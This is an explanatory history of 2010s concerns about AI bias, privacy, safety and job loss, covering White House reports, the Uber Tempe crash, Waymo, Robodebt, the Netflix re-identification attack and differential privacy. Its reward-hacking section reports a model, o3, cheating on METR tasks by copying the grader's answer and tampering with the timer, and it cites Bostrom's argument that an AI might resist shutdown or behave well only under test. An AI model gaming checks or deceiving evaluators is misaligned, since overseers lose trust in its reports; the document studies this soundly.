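# Bias, Privacy and Safety Concerns about AI in the 2010s, and the Rise and Criticism of Responsible-AI Principles

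## Automated decisions in the 2010s and the worries about bias, privacy and safety

During the 2010s, companies and public agencies increasingly used software to help decide which advertisements people saw, whether banks lent to them, which job applications recruiters read and which streets police patrolled. An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly influences such decisions, using either fixed rules or a model learned from data. Critics of these systems raised concerns about bias, privacy and safety. From about 2017, efforts to address these concerns were grouped under the name "responsible AI", which covers work to make AI fair, transparent, accountable, safe and respectful of privacy.

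Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. For example, two loan applicants with the same income and repayment record should not get different answers because one lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Researchers disagree about which differences are unjustified, and have proposed several competing mathematical definitions of fairness. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and put right any harm it causes. Transparency can mean disclosing how a system works, what data it uses, or why it made a particular decision. These are different kinds of disclosure, since a bank could publish its entire scoring code and still leave an applicant with no idea why it refused her.

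### From written rules to learned models

According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey for the Obama White House, the AI boom began around 2010. Shops, social media and governments had collected large amounts of data, better learning methods could use it, and faster computers made those methods practical. The best program's error rate on a popular image-recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people.

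Advertisers were already using such methods to choose which ads to show. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they have no dealings with, soon followed. The Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014) reported that some firms held profiles on hundreds of millions of consumers and sorted them into segments with names like "Credit Crunched: City Families" and "Rural and Barely Making It". Others sold scores for a person's job security, frailty or suitability as a tenant. Employers could screen applicants with a model trained on past hires, and some judges consulted risk scores at bail and sentencing. Police departments tried software that forecasts crime, and carmakers and Google were testing self-driving cars.

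A learned model differs from a fixed rule in where the rule comes from. Suppose a company wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. Under the older approach, the expert system, programmers interview people who know about fraud and turn the answers into code: block the attempt if it comes from a new country after five wrong passwords, say. A machine-learning team starts from past log-ins instead, each marked fraudulent or genuine with hindsight, and splits them into a training set and a test set. It picks a model, a mathematical form with adjustable parameters, which the Council likened to a box with knobs on the front. Real models can have many millions of knobs. The team also picks an objective function, a score that rises when the box's answers match the training examples and, usually, when the rule stays simple. In symbols, training looks for the parameter values θ that maximise

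Fit(θ) − λ · Complexity(θ),

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. Then the team runs the finished model on the test set, which played no part in the training, to see how well it handles new cases.

Nobody writes the rule that a model learns from examples, and often nobody can understand it. People can inspect every parameter exactly, but there are too many to make sense of. Trade secrecy is a separate obstacle, though consumer scores in 2014 often had both problems. The model also picks up whatever patterns are in its examples. If a firm's past hiring favoured one sort of person, a model that looks for candidates who resemble past hires will keep favouring that sort of person.

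Bias can arise even when the data are sound and the developers mean well. The Council repeated an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Some websites require real names and use a model to detect false ones. The model may learn that a first name that occurs only once in the data is probably invented, which is a useful clue for the population as a whole because invented names tend to be fanciful. But a small ethnic group with its own names will also have many that occur only once, so the model will flag its members more often simply because there are fewer of them.

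A written rule can be as unjust as a learning algorithm, though a court can at least read the rule. For decades American banks refused to lend in neighbourhoods they had outlined on maps, a practice known as redlining.

### Two White House reports

The first of the two reports came from a review that President Obama announced on 17 January 2014, in a speech about reforming US signals intelligence. He asked his counselor John Podesta to examine what large-scale data collection meant for the country. The fact sheet for the White House's *Big Data and Privacy Working Group Review* describes a 90-day review focused mostly on privacy laws and norms, and on whether an existing proposal for a consumer privacy bill of rights was still suitable. Podesta's group held three university conferences and received more than 70 written responses.

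In May, the group reported an important conclusion: big data can do harm "beyond damages to privacy", above all by discriminating against individuals and groups, whether or not anyone intends it. The group feared that companies might "digitally redline" unwanted customers, tenants or borrowers. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Common Dreams (2014) that it was important to recognise discrimination as "different from privacy".

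A privacy harm usually involves someone learning or revealing something they should not. Discrimination can happen even with data that a person shared willingly, and hiding a sensitive fact such as race may not prevent it, because a postcode can act as a proxy for race.

The group's evidence was weaker than its conclusion. One of its main examples was Street Bump, a Boston phone app that detected potholes when a car jolted. Poor and elderly people were less likely to carry smartphones, so the app could have directed repairs to richer streets. The city noticed this before launch and gave the app first to road inspectors, who cover every district. The other example was E-Verify, a federal database that employers use to check whether a new worker may legally work. A 2009 evaluation found that it initially wrongly failed to confirm 0.3% of citizens, compared with 2.1% of non-citizens. Over five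 years, initial mismatches fell by 60% for citizens and 30% for non-citizens, so they became rarer for both groups, but the relative gap between the groups grew.

Critics at the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, called these "almost non-examples" and complained that the benefits in the report were concrete while the harms were hypothetical. Paul Bond, a privacy lawyer whom the Los Angeles Times (2014) interviewed, also warned against exaggerating the danger. On the evidence available in 2014, they were largely right. Boston had prevented the first problem, and the second came from matching names across government files, which causes errors for people with several surnames, not from a learned model. The report gave only a few lines to a better example, in which retailers used an algorithm that gave bigger discounts to people in higher-income areas, possibly because shops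 there faced more competition. The White House could point to a plausible mechanism and a long history of redlining, but it did not yet have many measurements, and the group asked for more research on the harm that scores and algorithms do. A workshop of computer scientists took up that request in December 2014.

By October 2016 the White House was discussing these concerns under the name of AI. The National Science and Technology Council had run five public workshops and read 161 responses, and its report covered fairness, safety and governance in one chapter. insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) summarized the aim as applications that are "fair, safe, and governable". The Council grouped these topics for a technical reason. A model that turns down good applicants and a robot that knocks over a vase both behave in ways their builders did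 not intend, and in both cases the builders owe other people evidence that such behaviour is unlikely. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one workshop that the best protection available was extensive testing, in which builders list the bad outcomes and create a test for each.

Governability was the vaguest of the three. Some workshop speakers compared AI tools to government agencies, which make decisions for the public because of their expertise but are subject to limits, oversight and a right to due process. These speakers wanted a similar theory for machines. The Council's own proposals were modest. It recommended that federal agencies take "extra care" with systems that affect individuals, review the conditions on grants that pay for such systems, and look for evidence that the systems work and are fair. It also recommended that universities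 teach ethics to AI students, though it added that "ethics alone is not sufficient" without technical means to act on it.

### Three vocabularies and their remedies

Bias, privacy and safety each came with a profession and a ready-made remedy.

American civil-rights laws against bias bar lenders, employers and landlords from deciding by race, sex or religion. In some fields they also bar practices that harm one group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the intent. These laws work only if people can find out what happened to them. In credit they often could, because a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them, and they may see the file and correct it. Those rights did not cover marketing scores or identity checks, even where a company used them in much the same way as a regulated credit report. In 2014 civil-rights groups responded with the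 Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. EPIC's *Big Data and the Future of Privacy* lists the principles: stop high-tech profiling, ensure fairness in automated decisions, preserve constitutional principles, give individuals more control of their information, and protect them from inaccurate data. Podesta's group wanted federal agencies to hire technical experts who could recognise discrimination in data. It also noted that civil-rights groups could use the same data-mining tools to prove discrimination.

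**Privacy** fell under data-protection law, which since the 1970s had relied on notice and consent. Organizations were to tell people what they collected and why, and let them refuse. Learning from data strains this approach. Organizations often discover the valuable uses only after collecting the data, so no honest notice could have listed them. Analysts can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous records by combining data sets. Hardly anyone reads notices, either. The advertising industry had displayed its opt-out icon billions of times, but only a tiny fraction of users clicked it or knew what it meant. The President's science advisers concluded that notice and consent "is defeated by exactly the positive benefits that big data enables".

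The European Union went further than the United States by adopting the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. The regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a qualified right to refuse decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Congress never passed the consumer privacy bill of rights that the White House had recommended.

**Safety** had two meanings. AI safety is work on preventing harmful accidents and unintended behaviour in AI systems, and most people who used the phrase about cars and robots meant ordinary engineering. Their problem was that a machine leaving the "closed world" of the laboratory for the open one would meet things its designers had never thought of. The Council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that used a cleaning robot as its running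 example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision, and one allowed to experiment freely might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. The proposed remedy was to borrow methods from aviation and power plants: systematic verification, risk management, and the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Crashes and other accidents kept this kind of safety in the news.

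A smaller group worried about machines far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine could pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill, and would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published a milder open letter, whose signatories, including Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The attached research agenda covered topics from driverless-car liability to the control of superintelligent systems.

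The Council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of experts in industry, that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away, and wrote that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It also argued that even if the fears were justified, the government should do almost exactly what it should do anyway: work on present security, privacy and safety risks, and fund some longer-term research. The strength of that argument depends on whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Bostrom had given a reason to doubt that they do, which was that a capable enough machine might behave well during testing in order to be released, and so pass every test on Moore's list.

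### Job loss, the fourth worry

Losing work to a machine did not fit the language of bias, privacy or safety. Someone rejected because of a faulty score can complain of an error, but a typist whose occupation disappears has no such error to contest, so the remedies were training, wages and social insurance. In December 2016 the White House published a separate report on the subject and called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lost out.

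*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two", and this figure dominated the debate.

1. They took 702 occupations from a Labor Department database that records the skills and tasks of each.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers they labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 only if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0.
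3. They picked nine variables for things that machines did badly. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces stood for perception and handling; originality and fine arts for creativity; social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others for social skill.
4. A statistical classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine variables went with the labels. It gave every occupation a score f and turned the score into a probability, P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so that a score of zero means even odds.
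5. They added up all the jobs in occupations where P was above 0.7 and divided by total employment.

Of the 138 million jobs in 2010, 47% comes to about 65 million. This figure counts every job in occupations that scored above 0.7 and none in those that scored lower. It is not a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance.

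They also tested the method only against their own labels. They trained the classifier on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is good evidence that the researchers labelled consistently, but it cannot show that the labels were right, since there were no later outcomes to compare them with. *Behind the headline number*, a later review, found the worst problems in the labelling step, the subjective choice of which occupations a machine could take over completely.

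Frey and Osborne also listed the absence of human bias as an advantage of algorithms, citing a study in which Israeli judges ruled more generously after lunch. Within a year, Podesta's group warned that an algorithm can hide prejudice by appearing scientific. Both claims can be true, because software is unaffected by hunger but can consistently apply a prejudice from its training data.

The main challenge to the 47% estimate came from a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) argued that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, yet only 24% of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had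 a 92% chance, but only 4% worked with neither. Arntz and colleagues therefore used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They matched American respondents to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, estimated how the probability varied with tasks, education and other traits, and predicted a new probability for each worker. Only 9% of US jobs had a predicted probability of 70% or more. The average share across 21 countries was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

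The gap between 47% and 9% exaggerates the disagreement. Arntz and colleagues still used the 2013 probabilities, which relied on doubtful hand-labels. In their results, jobs no longer cluster at the two extremes, and many fall just below the 70% threshold. According to a press summary that the Center for Jobs reposted, a later OECD paper also found many jobs near that threshold, with 14% of jobs in 32 countries above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%. Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their own figure as job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates demand for labour.

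A decade later, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. It found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Young workers are the exception. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. The study's main finding is that employment in the more exposed group is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer beginners, rather than through dismissals.

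It is still unclear whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider that diagnosis flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the numbers as descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against the rival explanation that higher rates caused it.

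Layoff counts are a poor guide to a change that happens through hiring. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts put the cuts that employers blamed on AI at 208,000, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) dates the cuts back to May 2023. They amount to about 0.15% of the jobs in Frey and Osborne's count. Goldman still expects more, and *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a forecast in which companies delay most such layoffs until the next recession.

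The 47% figure was never a prediction of mass unemployment, and none has followed. The more telling error was about which workers would be affected first. Frey and Osborne found that risk fell as wages and education rose, but in 2026 employment is weak among young people whose work draws on codified knowledge, the kind that formal education teaches.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2019

- **2012:** A neural network from the University of Toronto wins the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The US Federal Trade Commission asks data brokers to be more open.
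- **2013:** Frey and Osborne publish the 47% estimate.
- **2014:** The White House reports on big data in May. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in the summer.
- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter on beneficial AI.
- **May 2016:** The news organisation ProPublica reports racial bias in a risk score that some US courts use.
- **October 2016:** The White House reports on AI.
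- **January 2017:** Researchers and executives draw up the Asilomar AI Principles in California.
- **March 2018:** An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona.
- **May 2018:** The General Data Protection Regulation starts to apply in the European Union.
- **June 2018:** Google publishes its AI principles.
- **February 2019:** More than 40 civil-society groups ask Congress to write civil rights into any privacy law.
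- **May 2019:** The OECD's member countries adopt principles on AI.

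## Accident reports, public inquiries and laboratory demonstrations

The White House reports of 2014 and 2016 described plausible ways that harm could occur but few measured harms. Better evidence on safety and privacy came from investigators, who used records and witnesses to reconstruct particular failures, and from researchers, who deliberately produced failures in simulations or with published data. An inquiry can establish what caused one failure, but not how common such failures are. Researchers who produce a failure on purpose prove that it is possible, but it may not happen in ordinary use.

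### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV carrying Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and the video from its cabin. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

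The car's radar detected Herzberg in good time, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The problem lay in how the software then predicted her path. It gave each object a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other"), assumed a typical goal for that label, and combined the goal with the object's past movements to predict a path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past movements. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

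| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
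| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and holds back its response |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³, so the car could have stopped in roughly 42 metres. It did not start braking then because each time the software relabelled the object, it discarded the evidence that the object was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

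By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for obstacles that were not there, so they had programmed a one-second wait in which the software could check the hazard again or the operator could take over. No alert sounded when the wait began. If the software still could not avoid a collision after the wait, it would only slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

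The Volvo's own emergency braking was also switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the two companies, the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the system's performance, since Volvo ran the test and assumed ideal sensors.

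All this left emergencies to the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators weakly and failing to adequately address automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The company had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed the cabin videos. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors.

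The board does not assign blame, and its findings cannot serve as evidence in a damages suit. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past movements when its label changed, left Volvo's braking system switched on, and put a second operator back in the car. Any one of these changes might have saved Herzberg, and an accident report can establish little more than that. Because the investigation started from a death, it could not measure how dangerous automated cars are in general, which requires counting both crashes and miles driven.

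### Waymo's safety record and its freeway problem

The best counts come from Waymo, the former Google project that now runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's published data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower.

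Estimating the human crash rate involves some judgement. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the police count to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) and the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. This adjustment could affect the result more, because the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

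The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

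The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is strong for city streets, but it does not extend to freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars drove into a freeway construction closure near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

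Waymo had already paused these rides once that year, after similar incidents in May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a July filing with the federal road-safety regulator, explains that a car might drive at speed into a freeway construction zone either because it fails to recognise the zone or because it gives too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo made changes and began restoring the rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a new recall in November, for which the company was still developing a remedy. The regulator was also asking why Waymo's cars had kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it.

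The 82% figure and the freeway ban are compatible. A crash rate would not include the freeway incidents, because none caused a collision, but a car that drives into a closed lane could one day hit a road crew. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, raised another problem with the record. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which means many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that may differ from today's.

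### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm through a simple averaging calculation. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency with those that employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the agency spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the scheme then based debts on the difference between this average and the income that people had reported.

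A simplified example shows how that creates a debt the recipient doesn't owe. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, lets a recipient earn $100 before it is reduced, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above that.

1. A woman works from July to December, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She claims no benefit.
2. From January to June she studies and earns nothing. She reports this truthfully and receives 13 × $500 = $6,500, all of it correctly.
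3. Her tax record for the year, which in Australia runs from July to June, shows $26,000 and gives no dates within the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each.
4. On an income of $1,000 she would have been entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.
5. The system concludes that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and demands $5,850. She owes nothing.

Averaging works only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the public inquiry, found that this was true of very few recipients. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, he pointed out that students were especially likely to be affected, since the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The method could also miss real debts. If the woman had dishonestly claimed the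 benefit while earning $2,000 a fortnight, averaging would have counted only half her income against her.

Before averaging, the agency asked people to explain the discrepancy. It went ahead with averaging if they did not answer, could not document pay from years earlier, or agreed with the tax office's figure. The woman in the example could therefore have triggered a false debt by correctly confirming that she had earned $26,000.

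Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It had heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public, and by how little interest officials had taken in whether it was legal. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese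 quotes her description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to a summary of the commission's findings, the averaging was inaccurate as well as unlawful.

Automation changed the volume of notices. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 the system was sending out about that many notices a week, with nobody examining each case first. The cause was not a failed sensor or something strange learned by a model, nor was it technical opacity, since anyone could have checked the arithmetic by hand. The inquiry is unusual in having a count of the harm, because the government had a record of the debts it raised, but the count covers only one scheme in one country. The error may have been wider, as Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a related practice, income apportionment, in which the agency averaged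 pay across two or more fortnights where the law did not permit it.

### Patient records at the Royal Free hospital

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began sending patient records to DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that would warn doctors when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury. The transfer covered about 1.6 million people and included records up to five years old. Most of those patients did not have kidney injuries, and hardly any knew about the arrangement until *New Scientist* reported on it in 2016.

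The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The trust argued that Streams was part of patients' direct care, for which British hospitals normally assume consent. But the app was still in testing when the transfer began, and the regulator was not persuaded that checking its safety required 1.6 million identifiable records. It also found that the trust had not properly informed patients, and that someone who had once visited the emergency department would not expect a technology company to hold their records.

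The regulator ruled against the hospital trust because, under the law, the trust controlled the data and DeepMind only processed it on the trust's behalf. It found that a project both partners had presented as beneficial had breached binding law. It did not find that DeepMind had leaked the records or used them for other products. The regulator imposed no fine and let the trust keep using the app, but required it to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit.

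Streams contained no machine learning. It applied a fixed formula that the National Health Service had already adopted for detecting kidney injury. The case became a standard warning about AI in medicine because of who received the data and how much, and it is weak evidence about machine learning itself.

### Reward hacking and other "concrete problems"

Laboratory work on safety mostly asked how learning systems might fail before they caused accidents, and it developed largely apart from the research on fairness. Its reference point was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that the White House had quoted. They described five problems, mostly with the same imaginary cleaning robot:

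1. **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker, and nothing in its instructions mentions vases.
2. **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose. If its designers measure cleaning by the amount of bleach used, it can pour bleach down the drain.
3. **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Its owner could settle every doubtful case but has no time to answer so many questions, so the robot must learn from a few answers.
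4. **Safe exploration.** The robot has to try new things in order to learn, and some experiments, like the wet mop in the socket, are ones it should never make.
5. **Robustness to distributional shift.** A robot that learned its habits in an office may use them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous, without registering that anything has changed.

The obvious fixes tend to create problems of their own. To prevent side effects, designers could subtract a penalty for changing the surroundings:

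reward = R(task) − λ · d(current state, starting state),

where d measures how far things have moved from where they began and λ sets the weight of the penalty. But a robot with this reward would also have a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the current state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That removes the incentive, though the robot must now predict an alternative history, and someone still has to decide which differences count.

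The paper was a research agenda with few results. OpenAI published a vivid result in December 2016, describing an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and circled there for as long as the game lasted. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

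The designers had assumed that a high score meant a good race, which was mostly true for human players. The learning method searched for points whether or not they came from racing well. Nobody was hurt, and this kind of fault arises easily in a video game with an unlimited supply of targets. In 2016 it was reasonable to ask whether systems that understood what their users wanted would still have the fault.

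METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3, which OpenAI had released that April, cheated on some tasks. Asked to write a faster version of a piece of code, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. METR detected such cheating in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks (30%), but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks (0.7%). The rate may have been higher in the first set because the scoring program was visible to the model there. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, its answer was no every time.

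Not knowing what the user wanted cannot explain that result. The result is also stronger evidence than the boat case, because METR found the cheating while measuring ability, in a model that people were already using. The rates apply to METR's tasks, though, and the difference between 30% and 0.7% is a good reason not to quote either as a general rate of cheating by models.

### Re-identifying Netflix subscribers

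The best-known demonstration in privacy research used data that Netflix had released about its customers. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a better method of predicting film ratings. For the contest it published about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers. It replaced names with numbers and assured the public that the data identified no one. It wrote that even customers who knew all their own ratings probably could not find themselves reliably, because the release covered less than a tenth of its data and included some deliberate errors.

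Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas at Austin, tested that claim in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). Their attacker knows a little about one person's viewing, perhaps from a chat at work: a few films, roughly how the person rated them, and roughly when. The attacker compares these notes with every record in the release and gives each a score,

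score = Σ wᵢ · (e^(−|rᵢ − r′ᵢ|/r₀) + e^(−|tᵢ − t′ᵢ|/t₀)),

summed over the films in the notes that also appear in the record. Here r and t are the rating and date in the notes, r′ and t′ are those in the record, and r₀ and t₀ set how much error to tolerate. The weight wᵢ is 1/log(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated film i, so an obscure film counts for more than a hit. The attacker accepts the best match only if it beats the runner-up by a wide margin, measured against the spread of all the scores.

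This method could single out 99% of the subscribers in the release using eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks. For 68% of them, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Hardly any two records look alike, because each person has seen a small and distinctive selection of the 17,770 films. Deleting names leaves those differences intact, and small errors in the data barely reduce them.

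These percentages come from a simulation that drew the attacker's notes from the released records themselves. They measure how distinctive the records are. A real attacker would also need to obtain such notes and know that the target was in the release. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore tried a more realistic test, using public reviews by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database. They found only two people whose reviews matched a Netflix record so closely that coincidence was very unlikely. For one of them, the best match scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best. Netflix never confirmed the matches. Neither person had agreed to publish the rest of their viewing, which could suggest their politics, religion or sexuality.

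A Netflix subscriber who had not told people around her that she was a lesbian sued the company as "Jane Doe" in 2009, fearing that the data it had released could expose her. Netflix settled the case in March 2010 and cancelled a planned second contest.

### Differential privacy

The Netflix attack worked because the company could not foresee what outsiders already knew. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith had proposed a definition of privacy in 2006 that makes no assumption about outside knowledge. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

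Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so an observer learns almost nothing from the output about whether a given person's record was in the data or what it contained. With a larger ε, an observer can learn more.

A survey technique from 1965 already met this definition. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

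A person who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A person who has not says "yes" only when the coin flips require it, with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and a "no" is likewise three times as likely from someone who has not cheated. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If someone thought there was a 30% chance that a respondent had cheated, hearing "yes" should raise that to only 56%.

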